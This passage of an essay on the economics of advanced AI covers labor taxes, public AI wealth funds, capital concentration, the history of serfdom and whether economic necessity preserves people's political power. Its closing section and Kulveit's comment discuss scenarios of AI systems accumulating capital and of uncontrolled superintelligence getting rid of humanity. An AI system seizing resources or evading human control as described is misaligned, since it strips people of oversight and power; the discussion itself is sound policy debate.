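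Lower taxes on labor avoid most of these objections. Officials don't have to define AI or predict what a tool will do, and companies have no reason to move abroad or rename their software. But Acemoglu and his co-authors don't expect taxes and subsidies to be enough. At the launch of their proposal, Acemoglu said that government alone couldn't change the direction of AI and that researchers in the industry would need different priorities, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026).

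Cutting taxes on labor would also weaken people's political leverage if that leverage depends partly on the taxes they pay. Suppose a government gets 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If total wages fall by a tenth because people stop working, it loses 6 percent of its revenue. If it has shifted most taxation to AI and gets only 20 percent from wages, it loses 2 percent. The shift would keep more people in work but make the government less dependent on them, which is what Drago and Laine fear. Irwin and colleagues recognize that governments funded by AI taxes may neglect their citizens, and want the tax in place before governments lose their reason to care. A tax that discouraged replacement would create less of this problem, because companies would keep their workers to avoid it and the government would go on taxing wages.

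## Whether owning AI could replace selling labor

If taxes and subsidies can't keep the accountant employed, she might still live on income from AI labor, meaning work done by AI agents that people would otherwise be paid to do. She would need to own something that gives her a share of that income. The assets people have proposed differ in how much they would pay her and who could take them away.

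### What people might own

Drago and Laine hope each person's AI agent will earn its owner an income, which the state would tax instead of the agent's activities. An accountant's agent might prepare returns for 500 shops while she answered the few questions it couldn't. She would still be working, though much less. If the agent could do all the work without her, it would compete with every other agent running on similar software.

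Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested giving everyone a slice of a future AI model's computing capacity, which he calls "universal basic compute". Business Insider quotes him as saying people could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot notes that he gave no further detail. If the slice were 1,000 hours of chip time a year, someone who resold it at $2 an hour would earn $2,000. If the price fell to 50 cents, she would earn only $500, even though her slice could do as much work as before. If computing became scarce, she would earn more, whereas a fixed cash payment wouldn't rise. Altman has since said he believes less in a universal basic income than he once did. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks quotes him as preferring collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else".

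People could also own shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund, or they could charge for their data. Drago and Laine favor marketplaces where people and small businesses sell access to their data, as long as the sellers don't permanently give up a valuable advantage for too little.

Drago and Laine want their ban on AI systems owning assets to become law before AI is good enough that companies are tempted to put it in charge. The blogger Zvi argues in *Dos Capital* that AI systems that could own capital would earn the best returns and end up with all of it, while systems that couldn't would find it hard to do business. A ban would also cover only legal ownership, so a person could own a company on paper and approve whatever its AI decides without reviewing it.

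### Proposals from companies and governments in 2026

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund on April 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains that the fund would include citizens who have no money in financial markets. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects, but the grants don't give anyone a share of OpenAI.

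Before it went public, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The fund might support nonprofits or pay money to "specific populations", but Anthropic hadn't said who would benefit or who would decide. Investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so the stake was worth about $50 billion. Divided among 340 million Americans, that would be a one-time payment of about $150 each.

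Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time tax paid in stock is far larger. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* reports that leading AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue would hand over 50 percent of their stock. The resulting fund would hold about $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year, or just over $1,000 per American. In Britain, *A Piece of the Machine*, by the member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026), calls for a National AI Dividend Fund.

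The United States already gives some children a small amount of capital. Reuters' *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids* (2026) describes Trump Accounts, which start with $1,000 from the government for citizens born between 2025 and 2028. At a 5 percent annual return, that grows to about $2,400 in 18 years, which would then yield about $120 a year.

The government has also been buying shares for itself. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports 43 announced deals for stock or the right to acquire it. The largest chip investment, $8.9 billion in Intel, rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks. A government can absorb that drop, but a household living off the same shares would have lost about a third of its capital.

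### What earns a return

Owning a capable agent won't bring in much money if anyone else can run the same one. Suppose an open-weight model can prepare a tax return with 50 cents' worth of computing. The first person to offer the service might charge $100, but competitors can download the same model and will undercut each other until the price is close to 50 cents. Customers then get cheap tax returns, and most of what they pay goes to whoever supplies the computing.

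Income therefore goes to the owners of scarce inputs, such as chips, energy and land. The rent a chip must bring in each year is

annual rent = V × (r + d) + c

where V is the chip's price, r is the owner's return, d is the fraction of its value it loses in a year, and c is the cost of running it. A $2,500 graphics card that earns 10 percent gives its owner $250 a year. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite an estimate that such processors lose 30 percent of their value annually, which adds $750. Running a 600-watt card around the clock at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $1,050. To earn her $250, the owner must therefore collect about $2,050 a year, or 23 cents for every hour of the day and night. She may struggle to find customers at that price, because data centers use their hardware more efficiently.

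Chips can earn much more than 10 percent during a shortage, but high prices give manufacturers a reason to make more of them. Nobody can make much more land, so landowners are better protected from competition. Even so, Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5 percent of world income, and they think this share may stay low for a long time. They add that inventors usually keep little of the value of a new technology. Most of the gains from railroads, for example, went to people who bought and sold the goods the trains carried.

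Exclusive data can also earn a return. An accountant's records on 200 clients are valuable while nobody else has them, but a buyer can keep a copy, so she may be paid only once. Most people's data is worth less because a company can use somebody else's instead. If a company with a billion users paid them a tenth of its $50 billion in annual revenue, each would get an average of $5 a year. Nobody can copy her clients' trust in the accountant, but she has to stay involved to earn money from it, so this income is closer to a wage.

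### How much capital would replace a wage

At a 5 percent return, replacing a $60,000 wage takes $1.2 million of capital ($60,000 ÷ 0.05). Few people have nearly that much. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The median American house costs $411,000, so someone who owned one outright would have about a third of the $1.2 million and would have to sell the house to invest it.

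Stock is distributed even less equally than wealth as a whole. The wealthiest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the public stock that households hold, and the next 9 percent own 39 percent. The bottom half own 1 percent. The average household in the top 1 percent therefore owns 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half.

Even Sanders's fund would come to only about $20,600 per person, so at a 5 percent return, each American would need 58 such stakes to replace a $60,000 wage. But Trammell and Patel think interest rates would probably be many times higher than that in an economy where machines do nearly everything. At 20 percent, $300,000 of capital would replace the wage. Shares in AI companies could also be worth far more by then. If the fund's payments grew tenfold, each person would get about $10,000 a year.

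Ownership could therefore replace wages more easily in the future where people most need it to, but they would have to acquire the capital first. Most people today save from their wages. Someone who reaches adulthood after her labor has lost its value couldn't do this, so she would depend on an inheritance, a gift or the state.

### Why capital might concentrate

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more than others and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As capital accumulated, it became less valuable because a worker can use only so many tools, so interest rates fell. Labor became more valuable, so wages rose. Once machines can do all the work, owners can keep adding machines without needing more workers, and this process no longer limits inequality.

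Trammell and Patel measure the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the US figure to rise above 0.75, because poorer households' wealth is often a home, which is of little use to an automated economy, while the Gini coefficient for stocks is probably well over 0.9.

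Differences in returns would then widen the gap. Suppose one family has 100 times as much capital as another, and its wealth grows by 8 percent a year while the other's grows by 4 percent. After 50 years, the richer family would have about 660 times as much as the other. Rich investors can also buy into private companies that small investors can't, and these companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. A poorer family that sold its shares to pay for an emergency might never recover, because nobody in it could earn the money back.

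Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital. They would also tax large inheritances, subsidize small ones and help small investors pool their money. They concede that taxing capital would slow growth and require international cooperation, because investors can build their next factory in a country with lower taxes.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labor's share of income would fall to zero only if machines could perfectly substitute for people at everything or capital grew forever. Investors would keep adding capital only if it always earned enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder because each new generation of AI makes the last obsolete. Capital's share might therefore rise to 60 or 70 percent and stop there. In that case, machines would still make workers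 more productive, and a tax that discouraged investment would lower wages.

Albrecht's objection is a good reason not to treat a world without wages as certain, and it weakens the case for taxing capital before wages disappear. But if capital received 70 percent of income, most people would have much more reason to care who owned it than they do now.

Zvi accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but rejects the assumptions, particularly the one that people would remain the owners. In a comment on their essay, Jan Kulveit describes how people might lose their capital without anyone seizing it. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would be better than people at choosing which to buy, so the human share could shrink toward zero. Zvi thinks that if people did stay in control, a very small tax could support everyone in comfort. He doesn't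 mind some people being vastly richer than others, but he worries that the richest could turn their wealth into power.

### Whether ownership gives leverage

Selling shares in an AI company doesn't deprive it of anything the way a strike deprives an employer of labor, because the data center keeps running for the new owner. Every kind of ownership also leaves the owner dependent on someone else. If the company stops paying a shareholder, for example, she needs a court to rule for her and officials to enforce the ruling.

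| What she owns | Where the income comes from | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| A personal agent | Her judgment, or the hardware it runs on | Clients, and the hosting company if she rents a server |
| An allotment of computing power | The price of computing | Whoever grants it or runs the data center |
| Shares in AI companies | Profits | Managers, courts and legislators |
| A stake in a public fund | Profits | Legislators and the fund's managers |
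| Data | Information others lack | Buyers who already have a copy |

Owning a machine at home is the kind of AI ownership most like having labor to sell, because the owner can switch the machine off. If 100 million households each rented out one 600-watt graphics card, they would control 60 gigawatts of computing, and businesses that relied on it would suffer if the households all switched off their cards together. But a coordinated shutdown would be as hard to organize as a very large strike, and customers could move their work to data centers.

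Shareholders can vote, but founders often keep control by holding shares with extra votes. If the founders own 20 percent of a company's shares, at ten votes per share, and the public owns the rest, at one vote per share, the founders have 71 percent of the votes. A company can also reduce a shareholder's influence by issuing new stock. If it doubles the number of shares and sells the new ones to somebody else, a 5 percent stake becomes 2.5 percent. The stake may be worth as much as before, because the company now has the buyer's money, but it carries half the voting power.

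A public fund could hold enough shares to influence a company. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use the fund's votes to block decisions that would harm the country. Although the government would gain leverage over AI companies, citizens wouldn't gain any over the government. A state that relied on AI dividends would resemble one that relies on oil, which is the situation Drago and Laine want to avoid.

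Trammell and Patel argue that only redistributing capital itself, rather than the income from it, would keep power widely spread. But people who own their shares outright can sell them, so Trammell and Patel suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people spend their capital to keep them and their heirs from ending up with nothing. Drago and Laine point to Russia's "shock therapy" in the 1990s, when a few oligarchs quickly took over the country's resources. Vladimir Putin later freed himself from their influence, so even great wealth didn't give its owners lasting power over the state.

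Large owners have one form of leverage, because governments compete for their investment. Trammell and Patel calculate how quickly an investor with equal capital in two countries could punish one of them for raising taxes. If capital earns 5 percent a year and the investor puts all the income into the other country, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the one that raised taxes after about a decade. If capital earns 100 percent, this takes no more than a year. A retired accountant with $20,000 in shares can't make that threat, and a government that competes for large investors may have less money for people like her.

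Trammell and Patel still believe democracy could survive, because people might have power through their ability to cause destruction even if they are no longer needed for production. Kulveit replies that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines. A state that feared such weapons would also have reason to keep its population small and tightly controlled. His reply is convincing, because a threat to the public gives a government an excuse to restrict the public's freedom.

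### How owning assets changes votes

Ownership may also protect people by changing how they and their neighbors vote. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, tested whether owning financial assets affects political choices. Before Israel's 2015 election, they randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to a control group or a group that received Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth $50 or $100. Those with assets made weekly trading decisions for up to seven weeks. Participants answered political questions in separate surveys so that they wouldn't connect the questions with the investments.

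In the control group, 36 percent voted for right-wing parties, which were skeptical of peace negotiations, and 25 percent voted for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart them. Assigning people assets reduced the right's share by 4 to 5 percentage points and raised the left's by 4 to 6 points. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later. The effect on votes was at least as strong among people whose assets the researchers had cashed out before election day, so these people weren't simply voting to raise the value of their own shares. Owning assets seems to have made them think more about what conflict costs the whole economy.

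The experiment is good evidence that even $50 of assets can influence votes, but it concerned a conflict that visibly affected share prices and didn't test whether owners can protect their property from a government or a company. Jha and Shayo also cite historical research by Jha suggesting that new financial assets helped to calm conflict in revolutionary England, the United States and Japan. This supports the argument that broad ownership gives more voters a reason to defend property rights. That protection lasts only while elections continue. A government can seize the shares of ten billionaires without losing many votes, but it could lose the next election if it seized the retirement savings of 100 million people.

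The same constituency might defend AI companies against regulation. The New Republic warns that Sanders's fund would make taxpayers depend on the success of companies that displace workers and build unpopular data centers. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Ethan Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may see such a fund partly as insurance against regulation. In Jha and Shayo's experiment, people with assets moved slightly to the right on redistribution and government intervention in markets, if they moved at all. An accountant who earns $60,000 from her work and $1,000 from an AI fund would still have good reason to vote for limits on automation. If she lost her job, the fund might be her only income, and she would have reason to vote against anything that reduced its profits.

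## Whether economic necessity is the right thing to protect

An accountant who lives on dividends relies on courts and legislators to protect her shares. If the economy needs her work, she can also protect herself by refusing to work. Whether governments should try to preserve this bargaining power depends on how well it has protected people in the past and on what everyone would have to give up to keep it.

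### The case for being needed

Being needed protects people even from those who don't care about them. Suppose a year of schooling costs a government $15,000 per pupil and eventually brings in $25,000 in extra taxes. Even a government indifferent to children has reason to pay for it. If AI takes the jobs those pupils would have done, and the extra taxes fall to $2,000, the school's funding depends on voters or on officials' goodwill.

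Economic necessity is also hard to remove. A legislature can abolish a benefit, or a law requiring human workers, in a single vote. But a power grid that depends on engineers will need them until somebody builds a replacement, which takes time and gives the engineers some warning.

Rulers who need people also have reason to keep other protections. The Intelligence Curse draws on the historian Ian Morris, who argues that social structures and values change during technological revolutions. Farming societies tended to be hierarchical and patriarchal. Industrial states needed educated workers, wealthy consumers, and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs to do their work. Drago and Laine grant that Enlightenment ideas mattered too, but they think liberal democracy spread largely because it was useful. The Soviet Union is a difficult case for this argument, since it industrialized and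 educated its workers without giving them free elections.

Drago and Laine respond to three versions of the hope that AI will end the competition that makes economic necessity important. Abundance might keep everyone comfortable, but they reply that rivalry and greed have no natural limit. A single well-meaning government or company might take over the world, but nobody could correct it if it or its successor became corrupt. AI might also help people coordinate so well that competition no longer shapes society. Drago and Laine would welcome that, but they expect AI to replace workers first.

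### When scarce workers became serfs

Enslaved people in the American South were economically essential because the plantations would have produced almost nothing without them. But they had little leverage, since their owners could use violence to stop them from leaving or refusing to work. To have leverage, workers must be able to withhold work that someone needs.

The economist Domar (1969) argued in *The Causes of Slavery* that a scarcity of workers can even be a reason to coerce them. Suppose a peasant can farm an empty plot and grow food worth ten silver coins a year. A landowner has to pay him about ten coins to work on an estate instead, which leaves almost nothing for the landowner. If the government forbids the peasant to move, the landowner can give him five coins' worth of food and keep the rest. Domar concluded that a society can't have free land, free peasants and landowners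 who don't work all at the same time.

His main example was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Moscow was fighting long wars, and reportedly had more than 300,000 men under arms in one of them. It couldn't pay them all from taxes, so it gave them land and expected peasants to support them. But from 1552 Russia also conquered the Volga region, and peasants left the center of the country for the better soil there. The biggest landowners wanted peasants to stay free to move because they could attract them with privileges and protection. The men who served in the army couldn't compete, so they pressed the government to stop peasants from moving, which it gradually did.

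Domar thought that slavery ends most surely when labor becomes abundant. Once wages fall close to subsistence, a free worker costs little more than a slave and is less trouble, so owning people becomes pointless. In his account, workers can therefore gain legal freedom because they have become less scarce. A tool that makes work more valuable can also give employers more reason to hold workers by force. Domar notes that Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separates cotton fibers from seeds, greatly increased the profitability of slavery.

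Domar argued that labor scarcity leads to serfdom only where a government is willing to restrict movement. Elsewhere, free land leads to independent farmers, as it did in the American North. He admitted that his hypothesis couldn't explain what happened in England after the Black Death.

### Opposite outcomes after the Black Death

The plague killed perhaps a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, which made labor scarce across the continent. In England, rents fell and peasants gained their freedom. But in Poland, Brandenburg and East Prussia, where peasants had been among the freest in Europe, lords eventually made them serfs.

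The historian M. M. Postan explained the English outcome by supply and demand: lords short of tenants had to compete for them by offering better terms. In *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976), Brenner objected that similar falls in population had led to opposite results. Serfdom gave lords power over whether peasants could leave. When labor was scarce, peasants had more to gain by leaving and lords had more to gain by stopping them. English lords tried to stop them by charging much higher fees for permission to leave, demanding more guarantors and limiting how many years a peasant could stay away. Brenner argued that the outcome depended on the balance of power between the two classes, and that English peasants won the conflicts that followed.

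Postan and John Hatcher replied that serfdom in the east arose later and in different circumstances. The historian Heide Wunder thought Brenner had underestimated how well eastern German villages were organized. Brenner defended his comparison in *The Brenner Debate* (1985), a collection of the main responses. The comparison is good evidence that scarcity alone doesn't free workers, but weaker evidence that class power decides whether they become free. To show that, historians need a way to measure each side's strength independently of who won.

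Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which both outcomes are possible. A worker who refuses an employer's terms ends up with

u − g

where u is what she could get elsewhere (her outside option) and g is the harm the employer can threaten to do her if she leaves. The employer pays for g, for instance by hiring guards. Threats let him offer her less, and they are worth most to him when her effort produces something valuable.

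Scarce labor encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, but it can also discourage coercion by raising what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a serf could earn 10 coins in a town, and his harvest is worth 20 to his lord. After a plague, the harvest is worth 26. If the town now pays 18, the gap between the two falls from 10 to 8, and the lord uses less coercion. If the town pays only 12, the gap rises to 14, and the lord uses more.

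Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that Eastern and Western Europe diverged because eastern towns were few and weak, so serfs had little to escape to, while western buyers kept the price of eastern grain high. They present this as a plausible reading of the history but don't test it.

Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, tested Domar's theory on 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, using a 1757 tax survey. Where labor was scarcer relative to land, landlords demanded more forced labor. The effect was moderate, and larger when the measure included work by the serfs' animals. Klein and Ogilvie also found evidence that weak towns helped keep serfdom strong. All the villages had the same laws, and the crown forbade landlords to compete for serfs. The study therefore supports Domar's theory for places where the state backs coercion, but it can't explain why a state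 does so.

Employers and governments that need people still have reason to stop them from leaving. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 largely because it was losing workers to the West, and many companies make employees sign agreements not to join a competitor. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because that employer has more to gain from coercion. Augmentation could therefore harm workers who have no right to quit and nowhere else to go. AI could increase the danger by making surveillance cheaper. A plan to keep people economically essential would also have to protect their freedom to leave and encourage them to learn skills that several employers want.

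### Influence without work

Retired people in rich democracies show that a group can have influence without working. Employers depend little on them, yet politicians are usually afraid to cut their pensions. This is because retirees vote in large numbers, and because younger voters expect to grow old and don't want to support their parents alone.

But retirees live in countries that still need most other adults. Current workers fund much of their pensions, and many people believe that retirees earned those pensions through decades of work. A country where almost nobody worked would have neither source of support. Retirees' influence is therefore good evidence that one person can keep her influence after she stops being needed, but not that everyone could do so at the same time.

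Norway is a closer comparison because much of its government's revenue comes from oil. Huang and Manning point out in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that Norway taxes oil at 78 percent and puts the money into a national fund that supports extensive social programs. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they already exist. However, most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway's experience doesn't show what happens when a government can do without their labor and taxes.

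### What staying needed could cost

A society that preserves the need for human work may also preserve tedious jobs and go without cheaper goods or new medicines. One commenter on Drago and Laine's essays proposed building AI that helps people only in limited ways, such as teaching them what humanity already knows and pointing out mistakes in their work. This would keep educated workers necessary, but patients with diseases that have no known cure would have to wait for a person to find one.

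Defenders can reply that people don't have to be needed for every task. An accountant could give up sorting receipts and still be needed for her advice, and AI could search for cures while people ran the hospitals. This is a good answer for tedious work, which many workers would like to hand over, but it is less convincing where human involvement slows down something vital. If a treatment would save 50,000 lives a year, a rule that delayed it by two years would lead to 100,000 deaths. To justify those deaths, advocates would need strong evidence that the rule protected people's political influence, and the history of serfdom is too mixed to provide it.

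Another objection is that the goal ties people's standing to their productivity. Children, full-time carers and people too ill to work would have no claim to standing of their own. Many countries once restricted voting to men who owned property or paid enough tax, and a campaign to keep people useful could revive the idea that people who are not productive deserve less say.

Drago and Laine's argument is about what makes governments treat people well, and someone can accept it while believing that everyone matters equally. Economic necessity can also protect people who don't work. A child with a severe disability may never have a job, but a government that needs her parents has some reason to care what happens to her. This protection is weakest for people with no working relatives, who often need it most. They would still need legal rights that don't depend on anyone's work.

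Economic necessity also does little to protect most people if only a few remain needed. Suppose 2 percent of workers can shut down the power grid and nobody else's absence would matter. Those workers could demand higher pay for themselves and leave everyone else with nothing.

A small group of workers who are still needed could also bargain for others. In August 1980, strikers at the shipyard in Gdańsk, Poland, kept striking in support of other workplaces after management had agreed to their own demands. The government conceded the right to form independent unions, though it imposed martial law in December 1981. A small group can therefore win rights for a whole country, at least for a time. But everyone else then depends on that group's goodwill, and the main attraction of being needed was that it protected people without relying on goodwill.

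### A foundation, a bridge or neither

People who worry about losing influence to AI disagree about how long human work has to remain necessary. Drago and Laine come closest to treating necessity as a lasting basis for influence. They want people to be able to create economic value and displace existing elites "well after AGI", although they accept that tools for workers won't be enough. Their position would be stronger if people working with AI continued to outperform AI alone as it improved, and if output still fell sharply whenever people stopped working. Experiments already count against this for many well-defined tasks, but they are weaker evidence about work that depends on judgment or local knowledge.

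Others see economic necessity as temporary, but think that while it lasts it gives people enough bargaining power to secure something more lasting. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Sam Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the fullest case for this view. They argue that by the time a country needs large-scale redistribution, the people who control AI may be able to avoid taxes, and everyone else may be too weak to make them pay. Citizens would by then be receiving benefits that the government could cut. Huang and Manning therefore think governments should spread capital, skills and access to AI beforehand, which they call predistribution.

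Huang and Manning's favorite precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans. It helped create a large middle class, and the homes veterans bought still provide wealth to their descendants. But the education was valuable because employers wanted educated workers. Training people to use AI will have less lasting value if AI later does the work without them. Huang and Manning reply that people who no longer work could still own shares in AI or delegate work to it.

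Several others want governments to act while people still have jobs. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes training vouchers and tax breaks to keep workers adaptable "before displacement hardens into economic exclusion". *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, the introduction to a series of essays, calls for new economic institutions before AGI has its full impact. In *Wages Vs. Wealth In The Coming AI Boom*, Gardels wants people to share in capital gains instead of bargaining over income.

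Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* recommends Australia's retirement savings system as a model. Employers and employees have paid into it since the early 1990s, and it is now worth $4.2 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. But under such a system, people may need to keep earning wages for decades before their investments can support them. An accountant who earns $60,000 a year and saves 12 percent of it at a 5 percent return would have about $478,000 after 30 years, which yields almost $24,000 a year. If she loses her job to AI after ten years, she would have about $91,000, which yields only $4,500 a year.

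The bridge's main weakness is timing, because workers feel the least urgency in the years when they can bargain hardest. Huang and Manning fear that voters won't support a universal basic income until labor markets collapse. Predistribution faces the same difficulty, because it requires people to pay for protection against a loss that most of them haven't suffered.

The bridge strategy would look better if workers' leverage faded over decades and the protections they won outlasted that leverage. The dockworkers' container royalty is a small encouraging example, since it has outlasted much of the work that containers replaced. But the dockworkers can still close the ports, so their case doesn't show that a protection survives once its beneficiaries have no leverage.

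The remaining option is to protect people's political power directly and stop trying to protect their work. The critic on LessWrong who worried more about AI-enabled coups, propaganda and lobbying leans toward this option, and suggests that these threats may call for different policies. Such policies might include limits on lobbying by AI companies, or a rule that only human soldiers and police may carry out arrests. Drago and Laine answered that economic pressures can act suddenly in a crisis. The critic replied that crises would speed up coups and propaganda just as much, so they were no reason to put economic power first.

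That reply is persuasive about priorities, and Drago and Laine concede that their essays mention propaganda only in passing. Their plan also includes stronger democratic institutions. But people need power to obtain direct protection and to stop a later government from repealing it. Direct protection would be a safer choice if countries whose governments hardly depended on their citizens' work had kept free elections for generations. Norway is an encouraging but incomplete example, and Oman's ruler improved his people's health without giving up control.

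Some technology leaders would also let work shrink, but their proposals mainly concern income. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that many of them favor "shared abundance" over slowing AI down or taxing wealth. OpenAI has suggested measures including a four-day week, and Jeff Bezos says the lower-earning half of Americans should pay no federal income tax. His proposal would leave those people with more money but make the government less dependent on them. Huang and Manning warn of this effect with the reversed slogan "no representation without taxation".

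### Critics who expect to lose control of AI first

Another commenter on LessWrong rejects the whole debate about jobs. They argue that AI able to run an economy by itself would already be extremely dangerous, because that economy would include companies able to make military, chemical and biological weapons. The commenter expects developers to go on to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, without understanding how it works. The developers would then lose control of it, and it would get rid of everyone, whether or not they still had jobs.

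Drago and Laine agree that this would make their concern irrelevant. But they see a serious chance that people will keep control of AI long enough for a few of them to use it against the rest, or for governments to stop caring about their citizens. They expect AI to improve gradually, and slow progress in robotics to limit how fast it can transform the physical world. Several countries and companies would then have powerful AI at the same time, and the balance of power among people would still matter.

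The commenter's objection is decisive only for someone who is almost certain that loss of control will come first. For anyone less sure, keeping people necessary might even help prevent it. As long as AI depends on people to run power stations and make chips, those people have a chance to shut it down, provided they notice the danger in time and act together. The objection is stronger against the other half of Drago and Laine's strategy, distributing capable AI widely, because each additional group that can modify a powerful model could lose control of it.
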